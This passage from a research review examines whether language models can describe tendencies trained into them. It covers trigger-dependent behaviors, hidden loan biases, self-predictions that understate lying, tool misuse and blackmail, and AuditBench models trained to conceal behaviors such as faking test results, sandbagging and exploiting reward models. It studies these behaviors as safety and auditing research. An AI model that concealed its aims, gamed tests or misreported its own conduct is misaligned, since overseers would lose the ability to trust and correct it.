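Self-reports would be especially useful for behavior that appears only under certain conditions, since ordinary testing can miss it. Betley and colleagues trained models in which the secret word depended on an invented "SEP region code" in the user's message. The word was "bark" for codes beginning with 392 and "ring" for codes beginning with 718. The researchers then asked the models whether their behavior depended in an unusual way on some feature of the user's message. The models gave "yes" an average probability of 0.95. The average was 0.75 for models trained on the same kinds of conversation but with codes unrelated to the words.

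Since models without a trigger also usually answer "yes", that answer is only weak evidence that a particular model has one. Suppose half of a large group of models have a trigger, and treat the two probabilities, 0.95 with a trigger and 0.75 without, as the rates at which models answer "yes". A "yes" would then raise the chance that a model has a trigger from 50% to only 56%, or 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.75). A "no" would be more informative, lowering the chance to 17%, or 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.25).

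The models also could not name the trigger when asked which code a user would have if the model wanted that user to say "bark". Yet when a message contained a code, they could describe the goal that went with it about as well as models with only one goal. The training data always gave the code first and the behavior second. Betley and colleagues attribute the failure to the reversal curse, a known weakness in which a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer which thing is B. A person who had deliberately learned what the two codes meant could answer in either direction.

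### Exact preferences

A taste for risk has a single direction, and many common words describe it. Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models could report more exact preferences that had no names. They invented 100 characters with different shopping tasks. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. Each character had random weights for five attributes, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 examples, 50 for each character, showing which option the model would choose if it were that character.

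The researchers then had the models make 50 new choices as each character and fitted weights to those choices. The fitted weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so both models had learned the preferences well. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making a choice but report only how heavily they were weighing each attribute. They averaged ten reports for each character.

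Reported and fitted weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, so the reports accounted for 29% and 25% of the variation in the fitted weights. The models could report a good deal about preferences they had seen only in example choices, but their own choices reflected those preferences much more accurately than their reports did.

In a second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues tried to improve the reports by fine-tuning the models further on correct reports for 50 of the characters. They tested the models on the other 50, then repeated the process with the two halves swapped. The correlations rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. The training must have taught the models something general about turning learned preferences into numbers, because it included no reports about the test characters that they could have memorized.

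Plunkett and colleagues note that these correlations are close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found among people choosing homes. But the people had not been trained to report their weights, and they were describing their own tastes rather than a character's.

### What random weights rule out

Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, and the models could not have worked out which from common sense or pretraining text. The models did not learn the intended weights perfectly, so some of their original, more conventional preferences might still have influenced their choices, and common sense might then have helped them describe those choices. But common sense could explain very little of the later accuracy, because the original models' answers were almost unrelated to the fine-tuned models' fitted weights.

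None of this shows how the models arrived at their reports. The models may have retrieved a stored fact, as Singh and colleagues argue. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspected.

The use of characters makes the reports harder to interpret. A model that reports Macbeth's weights might be drawing on knowledge about Macbeth, as a reader might describe the tastes of someone in a novel. That knowledge could still guide the model's choices when it plays Macbeth, but the experiment cannot show whether the model is describing what drives its decisions or a person it has learned about. The Quanta-Lingua results suggest that describing a person may be easier for models.

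Plunkett and colleagues' third experiment did not have the safeguard of random weights. The researchers created 100 new characters and did not train the models on the characters' preferences. When choosing between two cereals for Jean Valjean, for example, a model relied on whatever it already assumed he would like. The researchers fitted weights to 100 such choices per character and compared those weights with the models' reports. Before the training on accurate reports, the correlations were 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini. Afterward they were 0.71 and 0.70.

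These native weights are closer to the tendencies that people would most like models to report, since nobody deliberately trained them in. But a model may use the same general knowledge about poor men and breakfast both to choose a cereal for Valjean and to describe his priorities. An outsider with that knowledge might describe his priorities as accurately, but the experiment did not test this. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* found that every model in one family except the smallest reported native weights better than chance, and suggests common sense as the explanation.

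The improvement after training is harder to explain by common sense alone, because a model learns nothing about cereals from reports of random weights. But the training may have taught the models to use the scale better. For example, a model might at first give price a high positive number to show that it matters, and later learn that a preference for low prices should get a negative number. Its reports would then become more accurate even if its access to its own preferences had not improved.

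### False reasons for biased loans

*Do models say what they learn?* (2025), a study that its researchers call preliminary and incomplete, found that a model did not mention a bias they had trained into it. They told Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, to act as a loan officer and judge whether applicants would repay. The model had to write out its reasoning before approving or rejecting each $5,000 loan. The researchers rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American, and for formatting its answer correctly, but not for any particular reasoning.

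The model learned the bias within about 150 training steps. On 2,000 new applications, it followed the bias about 99.5% of the time. It mentioned nationality in 43.9% of its answers, about as often as before training, but usually only while summarizing the application and never as a reason.

The researchers gave the model two applications that were identical except for nationality. Both applicants were 65 and spent $1,090 more a year than they earned. The model described the Canadian's deficit as a minor concern and recommended approval. For the American, it treated the same deficit as a sign of financial strain, added that he might soon retire, and recommended rejection. Someone who saw only one of the applications might find the model's explanation convincing.

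The model may have avoided mentioning nationality because developers usually train chat models not to discriminate openly. The researchers therefore tried more acceptable factors, such as education, occupation and age. The model still cited most of these only some of the time, even though they almost completely determined its decisions. It often mentioned income and expenses, but inconsistently. When the researchers rewarded it for approving people who spent more than they earned, it described small deficits as harmless and small surpluses as worrying.

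These omissions may have arisen because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already sometimes writes. If the model never writes "I am approving this because the applicant is Canadian", training cannot reward that sentence. Here, training instead repeatedly rewarded conventional explanations that happened to end in the right decision. If, before training, a model tended to decide correctly when it cited the relevant factor, it usually cited that factor somewhat more often afterward.

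### Testing whether the reasoning mattered

The model could have based its recommendation on nationality alone, so that its written reasoning had no effect. To test this, the researchers took 1,200 answers whose reasoning did not mention nationality. They changed "Canadian" to "American" in the application, or the reverse, kept the original reasoning, and had the model produce only a new recommendation.

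About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. All of them should have if the recommendation depended entirely on the written reasoning, and almost none should have if it depended directly on the application, because the model followed nationality so closely. The researchers concluded that nationality mostly affected the recommendation through the reasoning. It led the model to write a favorable or unfavorable assessment, which the model then followed.

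Commenters on the study questioned how much this showed. Many of the explanations ended with a sentence such as "the risk of default is relatively high", which practically gives the recommendation. One commenter was surprised that as many as 15% changed. Another argued that the model had decided before it started writing, and that the text merely recorded the decision.

One of the researchers then let the model add to the original reasoning before making its recommendation, and the share of unchanged recommendations fell to 75%. When the researcher deleted the second half of the reasoning and had the model write a new ending, the share fell to about 37%. Nationality therefore kept influencing the model as it wrote. The finished reasoning affected the final answer but left out what had shaped the reasoning. A loan officer could make the same mistake if a surname made her worry about an applicant's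 debts and she then truthfully said she had rejected him because of the debts.

All of these results concern the reasons the model gave for individual decisions. The researchers did not ask it later whether it favored Canadians, and it might have admitted the bias if they had. Betley and colleagues asked their risk-taking models only about general tendencies, so those models might have given false reasons if asked why they chose a particular lottery.

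### Why some models succeed and others fail

The successful and unsuccessful cases differ in several ways at once.

| Planted behavior | Model | Training | What researchers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter model | Examples | Answers to later questions | Usually right about the direction |
| Random weights | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Examples | Answers to later questions | Moderately accurate |
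| Favoring Canadians | 7-billion-parameter model | Reward | Reasons for individual decisions | Bias never given as a reason |

A model's size probably affects whether it can describe behavior it learned in fine-tuning. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* describes a repeat of the random-weights experiment on Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. All of them learned to make choices that correlated with the intended weights at about 0.9. Only the 32-billion-parameter model showed signs of learning to report the weights, and accurate reports appeared later in training than accurate choices. In a similar comparison of two Gemma models from Google, only the larger one gave accurate reports. Since every model had learned from examples, these differences cannot be due to reward training. They also suggest that the 7-billion-parameter loan model might have failed to report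 its bias even if the researchers had asked about it directly.

*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) compares two ways of teaching an 8-billion-parameter model to leave five ingredients, including garlic and butter, out of recipes. Some copies of the model learned from example recipes that used substitutes for these ingredients, and others were rewarded for leaving them out. With either method, the share of dishes for which the model avoided all five rose from 4% to about 90%.

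Agarwal then asked the models which ingredients they would avoid in a dish but a traditional chef would use. On average, the models named 0.16 of the five ingredients after learning from examples and 0.07 after learning from rewards. The original model had named 0.48. Adding 20 examples that explicitly listed the five ingredients to the training data did not help.

Learning from examples therefore does not guarantee a good report, and training with rewards may make reports worse. But answering Agarwal's question took more than self-knowledge. The original model had no ban to report, so its 0.48 means only that it sometimes happened to name those ingredients. Training also made the models' answers about what chefs use worse. When asked about a chef's version, the original model included at least one of the five ingredients for 93% of the dishes, compared with 36% after training on examples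 and 14% after training with rewards. The reward penalized the ingredients' names wherever they appeared, and a model that has learned not to write "garlic" will have trouble writing that it avoids garlic.

The Make Me Say models had also learned not to use a particular word, yet they could pick it from a list or write a definition of it. Agarwal's models had to produce the names themselves. They were also much smaller than GPT-4o, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the question from the effect of model size.

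One commenter on the loan study proposed that the type of behavior also matters. A model may already have an internal representation of unsafe code that fine-tuning can switch on, but it probably has no equally simple representation of favoring Canadians. The weak reports about apples fit this suggestion. The results with random weights fit it less well, because GPT-4o could partly report combinations of preferences that surely had no existing representation. But GPT-4o did have names for the five attributes, and the question listed them, as it did for the people choosing homes.

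GPT-4o could describe behavior that it had learned only from examples, which counts against the simplest version of the idea that a model's reports depend on how it learned a tendency. The loan study seems to count against the rival idea that models report narrow, easily named tendencies well, since favoring Canadian applicants is such a tendency. But until someone asks a model with this bias which applicants it favors, its failure to mention nationality in individual decisions shows only that it did not volunteer the reason. A fairer comparison would train the same bias into two copies of one large model, using examples for one and rewards for the other, and then compare the reasons they give for each loan decision and their later answers about nationality.

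## Can models describe tendencies that nobody planted?

Most of a model's tendencies come from ordinary training, and researchers have to measure them before they can judge how well the model describes them. Some researchers look for factors that change individual decisions but that the model doesn't mention when it gives its reasons. Others measure how often a model does something and compare that rate with the model's own prediction.

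The work on missing reasons goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023), which argued that a model's written reasoning can sound sensible without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

### Loans that depend on one sentence

Testing for missing reasons used to require someone to guess a factor, such as race, and build test cases for it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* automates the guessing. A language model reads 30 loan applications and suggests what might sway a lender, such as an applicant's religion or the tone of the application. It doesn't see any of the tested model's decisions. For each factor, a language model then writes two versions of many applications, one that adds or emphasizes the factor and one that removes it. The tested model then decides on both versions.

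A decision can flip between the two versions by chance, but chance flips should favor each version about equally often. Suppose that in 2,500 pairs, the model approves only the version with the factor 220 times and only the version without it 130 times. If the factor had no effect, the difference between those counts would typically be about √(220 + 130), or 19. The actual difference is 90, nearly five times as large, which is very unlikely to be chance. The researchers also required stronger evidence when they tested more factors, because a few out of many factors that have no effect will seem to matter by chance.

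They then examined the reasoning behind the flipped decisions. If the model cited the factor as a reason in no more than 30% of those decisions, they called the factor an "unverbalized bias". Repeating an applicant's religion while summarizing the file did not count as citing it as a reason. They used "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions, fair or unfair.

The researchers tested seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and xAI on the loan applications, 1,336 resumes for a software engineering job and 1,500 university applications. The table shows how many of the seven had each kind of unmentioned bias.

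| Task | Favoring women | Favoring racial or ethnic minorities | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 5 | 5 | Spanish ability (1) |
| Loans | 5 | 2 | Good English (3), formal tone (2), minority religion (1) |
| University admission | 3 | 4 | None |

The study reports 22 gender biases, all favoring women, and 21 racial or ethnic biases, all favoring minorities. Several of these are the same bias described differently, because the method often suggested one factor in several forms. Hanson and colleagues found biases in the opposite direction among human mortgage originators, so someone who assumed that a model simply copies human lenders would describe these models wrongly.

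Most of the shifts were small. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, approved loan applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence linked them to a minority religion, or about 92 extra approvals in 2,500. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that flipped. In one pair with identical finances, it called the applicant's debts an insurmountable problem in one version and said creditworthiness outweighed them in the other. The model that researchers had trained to favor Canadians was similarly inconsistent about budget deficits, but nobody had set out to make Claude favor applicants linked to minority religions.

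To check their method, the researchers prompted one Google model to favor certain applicants, either secretly or openly. The method detected 85% of the secret biases and correctly set aside all the open ones. It is less reliable at identifying exactly what affected a decision, because rewriting a name or a sentence can change more than intended. The researchers discarded 42% of the suggested factors for this reason. The method also can't find a factor that the first model never suggests.

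Grok 4.1 Fast, from xAI, mentioned demographic factors far more often than the other models. It mentioned one factor related to race in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But a model can mention a factor and still misreport its influence. In university admissions, Grok cited applicants' backgrounds as a point in their favor, which may be a correct report. In loan decisions, it noted such details and called them irrelevant. The method counts this as a mention, even though the remark would be a false self-report if the details shifted the decision.

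Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason at length, showed the same number of unmentioned biases on the loan task as a related model without that training.

Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, studied the same gap with questions that invite stereotypes. In one illustration, two people of different races go to a restaurant, the restaurant blows up, and the model has to say who did it. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. Across five models and 11 kinds of bias, the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers was below 0.6 in most cases. Giving the models unbiased reasoning to start from still made their answers less biased, so the reasoning had some effect.

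Rajwal and colleagues contrast their models with people, who they assume have biased thoughts when they make biased decisions. But they did not test any people, and Nisbett and Wilson's participants often gave unobjectionable reasons for judgments that something else had influenced. Rajwal and colleagues' correlations may also be too low, because they used another language model to label which reasoning was biased, and labeling mistakes would weaken the correlations.

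### Fair answers and biased associations

The Implicit Association Test relies on response times, which have no clear counterpart in a language model. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, replaced it with a written task. The model receives a list of words and writes one of two names or group labels next to each. If the names are Julia and Ben, and the list mixes words about weddings with words about offices, the score is

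bias = (share of Julia's words that are about weddings) + (share of Ben's words that are about offices) − 1

Suppose Julia gets six wedding words and two office words, and Ben gets one wedding word and five office words. The score is then 6/8 + 5/6 − 1, or about 0.58. Zero means no association, and 1 means the model followed the stereotype every time. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote "white" next to all eight pleasant words and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones, which gives a score of 1.

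GPT-4 had done well on tests that asked about prejudice openly. When a question gave too little information to choose between people from different groups, GPT-4 correctly declined to choose 98% of the time. It also rejected blunt statements, such as the claim that women are bad at managing people. On the word task, however, eight models released in 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4, showed on average 19 of the 21 stereotypes that the researchers tested.

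Bai and colleagues also had the models make decisions. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which one on management. It tended to give Julia the wedding workshop. The models again followed 19 of the 21 stereotypes on average, though less strongly. GPT-4 was much less biased when it considered one person at a time. For example, it approved of female students studying science 91% of the time, compared with 100% for the humanities.

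These results seem to conflict with *Biases in the Blind Spot*, which found that models favored women and minorities, but that study used newer models and had them judge one applicant at a time. The direction of a model's bias may depend on whether it compares two people or judges one, in which case "Do you favor men?" has no single correct answer.

GPT-4 rejected stereotypes when tested openly and failed an indirect test, but this was not a false self-report, because it did not claim that its own choices were free of stereotypes. Bai and colleagues came closer to testing self-report when they had GPT-4 review its own answers, and it largely failed to notice the bias. The result can depend on the question, however. *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that when ChatGPT was asked how it might be wrong after completing the word task, it immediately pointed out the bias in its associations. Similarly,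 people in Hahn and Gawronski's experiments acknowledged more bias after a pointed exercise.

Neither result is evidence for or against introspection. In both cases the model could read the answers it had just written, and an outsider reading them could have found the stereotype as easily. Bai and colleagues also caution that an indirect measure cannot show whether a bias is conscious, in models or in people.

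### Asking models how often they misbehave

Blandfort and Pawar had models predict their own behavior before seeing any of it. They tested six small or medium-sized models and three leading models of mid-2026 (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran each leading model with its reasoning mode on and off, for a total of twelve configurations. Nine tests then measured what the models did. In one, the models made yes-or-no decisions about loans, jobs and parole for people of different ages, sexes and races. Others measured how often a model lied under pressure, misused a tool, broke an airline's booking policy for an insistent customer, or used blackmail in an invented company.

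In the test of giving in to users, a model answered questions in many academic subjects, and a simulated user then insisted that a different answer was right. The researchers calculated how often the model abandoned a correct answer in each subject and compared these rates with its predictions. To score well, a model had to predict the subjects in which it gave in most. The table gives average correlations with measured behavior across the nine tests, but the two rows about past behavior cover only eight.

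| Source of the prediction | Information provided | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | Description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | Description of the situation | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Its past behavior in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | The same record | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test items | 0.24 |
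| The model, about AI agents in general | The exact test items | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves | The exact test items | 0.35 |
| Average behavior of the other models | None from the model itself | 0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, whether the question was about the model itself or about AI agents in general. On average, a model's predictions had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behavior and 0.25 with the behavior of the other models. The predictions mostly reflected a theory of how AI systems behave, much as the participants' reports in the job-application experiment reflected a theory of how people judge applicants.

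The test with loans, jobs and parole comes closest to the loan officer's situation. When the models had only a description, their predictions of how an applicant's age, sex or race would affect their decisions correlated at −0.11 with the real effects. When they saw the exact cases, the correlation was 0.26, the same as for predictions about AI agents in general. Their self-predictions did add a little information beyond other models' behavior, with a partial correlation of 0.15. This may reflect a little self-knowledge, or the models may have noticed something in the cases that the other models' average behavior didn't reflect.

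### Flattering answers

Some of the failures came from flat denial. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would give in to users 0% of the time in every subject area, so its answers could not show where it was most likely to give in. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72% of answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49% when the same questions were asked about AI agents in general. The models seem to answer "Would you do this?" with a statement of policy, but give an estimate when asked about AI agents.

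On the six tests where a high rate means misbehavior, models working from a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When they were given the exact items, the gap was 9 points. The next table shows the bias of the predictions made from a description, with negative numbers for predictions that were too low.

| Behavior | About itself | About AI agents in general |
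|---|---|---|
| Misusing a tool under pressure | −42 points | −35 points |
| Lying under pressure | −34 points | −19 points |
| Blackmail and similar acts | −33 points | −17 points |
| Choosing a wrong answer to earn more points | −2 points | +31 points |
| Answering knowledge questions correctly | −8 points | −15 points |

In the last row, where a high rate reflects well on the model, the models rated themselves above AI agents in general, so they were not simply giving lower numbers for themselves. The flattering answer was also sometimes more accurate. When the models predicted how often they would choose wrong answers to earn points, their average prediction was nearly right, while their prediction for AI agents was far too high.

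Models also denied a behavior more often when the question made it sound worse. A small Google model at first predicted that it would choose the overvalued answer 75% of the time. When the researchers spelled out that this meant picking a wrong answer for points, its average prediction dropped to zero. Its behavior was the same in both comparisons, so at least one of its predictions was badly wrong.

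This looks like reluctance to admit something embarrassing, which surveys of people can sometimes get around. In one technique, respondents report only how many items on a list apply to them, so they don't have to admit to any particular one. Researchers then estimate how common the embarrassing item is by comparing the counts for lists with and without it. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with the smaller models on four of the tests and found no sign of hidden knowledge, though they could not fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

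### How much was there to know?

A model can't have special knowledge of itself where all models behave alike. If every model struggles with the same school subjects, for example, someone who knows how AI systems perform in general knows almost everything about each of them. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the measurable variation was specific to a model:

specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

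Here r is the correlation between a model's behavior and the average behavior of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that even a perfect prediction could reach, given the random error in the measurements. Suppose c is 0.90 and r is 0.45. Then r/c is one half, its square is one quarter, and the remaining 75% of the reliable variation is specific to the model.

The share was only about 4% for knowledge questions and 10% for choosing wrong answers to earn points, so poor self-knowledge on these tests means little. It was about 76% for the decisions about loans, jobs and parole, and 97% for breaking the airline's policy. The models therefore had a lot to report about their behavior on the airline test, but their predictions of their own violations barely correlated with the actual violations (0.01 when predicting from a description and 0.11 from the exact items).

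The airline result calls for some caution because it rests on only seven conditions per model, and even the "exact items" showed only how each conversation began. The model therefore had to forecast a long exchange with a pushy customer. A model may also be unable to report some things that are specific to it, just as we wouldn't expect a person to describe her exact walking pace on different days.

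Larger models did not clearly do better. On the four tests that allowed a fair comparison, the leading models' self-reports were only 0.02 better than those of the smaller models, and the data are compatible with anything from 0.12 worse to 0.17 better. Entries that scored higher on knowledge questions also tended to report on themselves somewhat better, but with only twelve entries, this could be chance. Where reasoning improved a model's predictions from the exact items, it usually also improved the model's predictions about AI agents in general.

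Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behavior. The models learned to predict the behavior in the records, but the training also changed that behavior, so a model could partly be describing how it behaved before the training. The improvement in prediction did not carry over broadly to other kinds of behavior.

### Predicting a single answer

Models have done better when asked about a single short answer of their own. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models, for example, what the second character of their response to a certain prompt would be, or whether they would choose the option that makes more money. The models had to reply at once, without first writing out the response or any reasoning.

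Untrained models did little better than always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior and tested it on new kinds of prompts. For comparison, they trained other models on the same examples to predict that model's behavior from the outside. Llama 70B predicted its own responses correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model overall, predicted Llama's responses correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. More training did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama leveled off at about 35%.

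The researchers next changed GPT-4o's behavior by fine-tuning it on 1,000 responses from another company's model, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its responses had changed, its predictions matched the new responses 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%. Its predictions therefore did not come only from memorized facts about its earlier behavior.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by internally working out the start of its answer and then identifying the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models failed when the answer was long. They did no better than guessing the most common outcome when asked to predict the main character's name in a story they would write, or whether their movie review would be positive.

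The advantage also disappeared for the one behavior this study shared with Blandfort and Pawar's, which was whether a model drops its first answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" Llama learned to predict whether it would do so with 74.5% accuracy, but GPT-4o learned to predict Llama's behavior with 76.5% accuracy. In both studies, an outsider could predict this behavior as well as the model itself could.

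The loan officer might be in a similar position. If someone hands her a file and asks what she would decide, she can notice which way she leans and answer well. To learn in this way how often surnames affect her decisions, she would have to imagine judging hundreds of files twice, once under each name. In some of Blandfort and Pawar's preliminary data, models seemed to use something like her method for a single file even when asked about another model. Their predictions of how another named model would do on knowledge questions matched their own results (0.28) better than that model's (0.21). But the related signs that models had an advantage in predicting themselves did not reappear in the final data.

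### The same behavior, old and new

Models have so far described planted behaviors better than unplanted ones, but the behaviors tested also differed in strength and in the type of report required. Betley's risk-taking models almost always chose the riskier lottery, while the unmentioned loan biases changed only a few decisions in a hundred. Betley and colleagues could accept a one-word answer, while Blandfort and Pawar needed a separate rate for each condition. Plunkett and colleagues did get moderately accurate reports of preferences that nobody had trained, though common sense could account for many of those reports. A better comparison would keep the behavior the same and change only how or when the model acquired it.

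Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this in *Introspection Adapters*. They wanted a tool that would make any fine-tuned version of a model describe what it had learned. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama-3.3-70B, each with a known behavior, such as always buying the cheapest home or adding mistakes when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of added weights, so that each copy would describe its own behavior when the adapter was attached. Finally, they attached the adapter to models with behaviors that were not in its training data.

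Many of those models came from AuditBench, a collection of 56 models built to test methods of finding hidden behavior. Each has one of 14 troubling behaviors, such as subtly promoting Russia's geopolitical interests, and was further trained not to admit it. With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 described their behavior correctly at least once.

The researchers compared old and new behaviors using two from AuditBench. In one, the model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treated other users normally. In the other, it responded to an impossible programming problem by writing the expected test results into the code and presenting it as a complete solution. Without an adapter, neither model admitted its behavior when asked directly. With the adapter, models that acquired the behavior after the adapter was trained reported the two behaviors in 22% and 26% of their answers.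 The rates were 8% and 10% when the base model already had the behavior during that training.

In the second case, every copy used to train the adapter already had the old behavior, but the correct answers described only what the researchers had added to that copy. The adapter could therefore have learned to treat the old behavior as normal. Similarly, if the bank trains the loan officer to report changes in how she works, she will mention the new debt limit before the routine she has followed for years. Shenoy and colleagues were surprised that the models reported the older behaviors at all.

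Both behaviors in the experiment were planted, one earlier than the other, so it does not quite compare planted tendencies with unplanted ones. It covers only these two behaviors, and the difference might be smaller or larger for a tendency left over from pretraining. It also depends on an adapter whose training rewarded reports of recent additions, so it provides little evidence about what a model would report on its own.

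Adapters also often make a model claim behaviors it does not have, usually ones from the adapter's own training. This was especially common with the unaltered base model. Another test used two models that had learned to perform worse than they could. With an adapter, they reported some such behavior in 33% of their answers, but AuditBench models without that behavior also reported it in 15.8%. An admission made with an adapter is therefore only a lead for researchers to check.

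### What silence means

The AuditBench models had been trained not to confess, so their denials do not show that they lacked the knowledge. The adapter may have given them a way to describe their behavior, or it may have weakened a learned refusal to do so. Most of the psychological studies described earlier avoided this ambiguity by choosing influences that participants had little reason to hide, such as the position of a pair of stockings.

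But training models not to confess can't explain every failure. Shenoy and colleagues also planted ordinary behaviors in Alibaba's Qwen3 models without training them to conceal anything. On their own, models of every size tested reported these behaviors less than 10% of the time, and the rate did not rise with size. An adapter that taught the models how to answer helped larger models more, raising the rate to 37.7% for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and 77.3% for the largest (14 billion).

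The most elaborate test model had 52 related behaviors that served one hidden aim, which was to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning. The researchers who built the test model had trained it on documents about these biases and examples of the behavior, then trained it not to disclose what it was doing. When Shenoy and colleagues asked it 100 general questions about itself, it admitted 2 of the 52 behaviors without the adapter and 16 with the adapter. One of the 16 was a behavior it had not been directly trained on but had developed by generalizing from the others.

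The model never stated the aim, with or without the adapter. The adapter had been trained to report one behavior per model, so it had not been trained to name a purpose that connects dozens of behaviors. The model may also have continued to conceal the aim, as it was trained to do, or it may have learned the separate behaviors without representing the aim in a form it could report.

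## What inside a network makes a tendency reportable?

Researchers examine a network while it makes choices and while it describes itself to find out whether it represents a tendency in a form it can report. For the same purpose, they change parts of the network and see how its answers change.

### Layers, activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the list and adds something to it. At the start, the activations represent little more than the token itself. After the last layer, they determine what the model is likely to write next. The layers work in order, so layer 38 can't use what layer 49 adds unless the model writes it down and reads it back.

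Three numbers can mark a point in a room. In the same way, thousands of activations mark a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. Researchers can push a model toward a concept by adding its direction to the activations. They compare two directions by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² · Σ bᵢ²)

The result is 1 for directions that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. For (4, 3, 0) and (4, 0, 3), it is 16/25, or 0.64.

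A model seems able to put only some of the information in its activations into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents a method that estimates, for each word in a model's vocabulary, which activations make the model more likely to say that word now or later. The representations it finds make up a small part of the total. They are readable mainly in the middle layers, because the early layers give mostly noise and the last ones mostly encode the next word. When these representations were suppressed, a model could still write fluently but had trouble with complex reasoning. In a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the method found the words "reward" and "bias". A model can therefore represent the concepts that make up an aim in a form it could put into words, whether or not it would state the aim when asked.

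### One direction for choices and words

Fine-tuning on a narrow behavior may do little more than add one direction to the activations. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemma 3 12B on the risky and safe choices that Betley and colleagues used. An adapter on a single layer about halfway through the network worked as well as adapters on every layer.

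The researchers then recorded what this adapter added to the activations at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of the 780 pairwise cosine similarities between these additions were close to 1 or −1, so the adapter was adding almost the same direction, or its opposite, whatever the text was about.

If so, the adapter should be unnecessary. Wang and colleagues replaced it with a single list of numbers, trained only on the same choices and added to the activations just before the model answered. The model then described its attitude to risk at least as accurately as the fine-tuned models did.

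Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, extended this to two other planted behaviors, writing insecure code and playing Make Me Say. They used the smallest possible adapter, which adds

(a · x) b

to the output of one layer. Here x is the layer's input, b is a fixed direction, and a determines how much of b to add. They compared it with a much larger adapter on all layers and with a single added direction that did not depend on the input. The table gives the share of the models' answers about themselves that the researchers classified as self-aware.

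| Planted behavior | Large adapter | Smallest adapter | Single trained direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Make Me Say, "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Make Me Say, "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents concepts such as caution, and that the parts of the network that handle various tasks already use these representations. Training on choices finds a direction that activates the concept, so everything that depends on the concept changes too. In their model trained to be safe, the ten words closest to this direction included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages, along with "clarinet".

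A simplified calculation shows why one direction would affect both choices and words. Suppose one part of the network compares gambles and another picks an adjective for the model's attitude. If each responds to some direction u, then adding an amount α of the direction v changes its output score by

Δs = α (u · v)

Let α be 4, and let u · v be 0.9 for the part that compares gambles and 0.5 for the part that picks the adjective. Their scores rise by 3.6 and 2, which multiplies the odds of the riskier gamble by about 37 and the odds of "bold" by about 7. The score of a part that deals with spelling, for which u · v is 0, doesn't change. So the model's self-description moves in the right direction, but not necessarily by the right amount. This would fit Betley's risk-taking models, which understated how much risk they took.

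It would also fit their tendency to call Lucy risk-seeking. A direction that means "risky" isn't tied to a particular person, so it could affect descriptions of anyone.

The directions that produce accurate self-descriptions also seem to be specific to each behavior. Bozoukov and colleagues found cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19 when comparing directions trained on risk with those trained on insecure code. Adding a direction from one behavior made the model describe itself as having the other in only 10% to 22% of its answers. They found no sign that fine-tuning had switched on a general faculty of self-knowledge.

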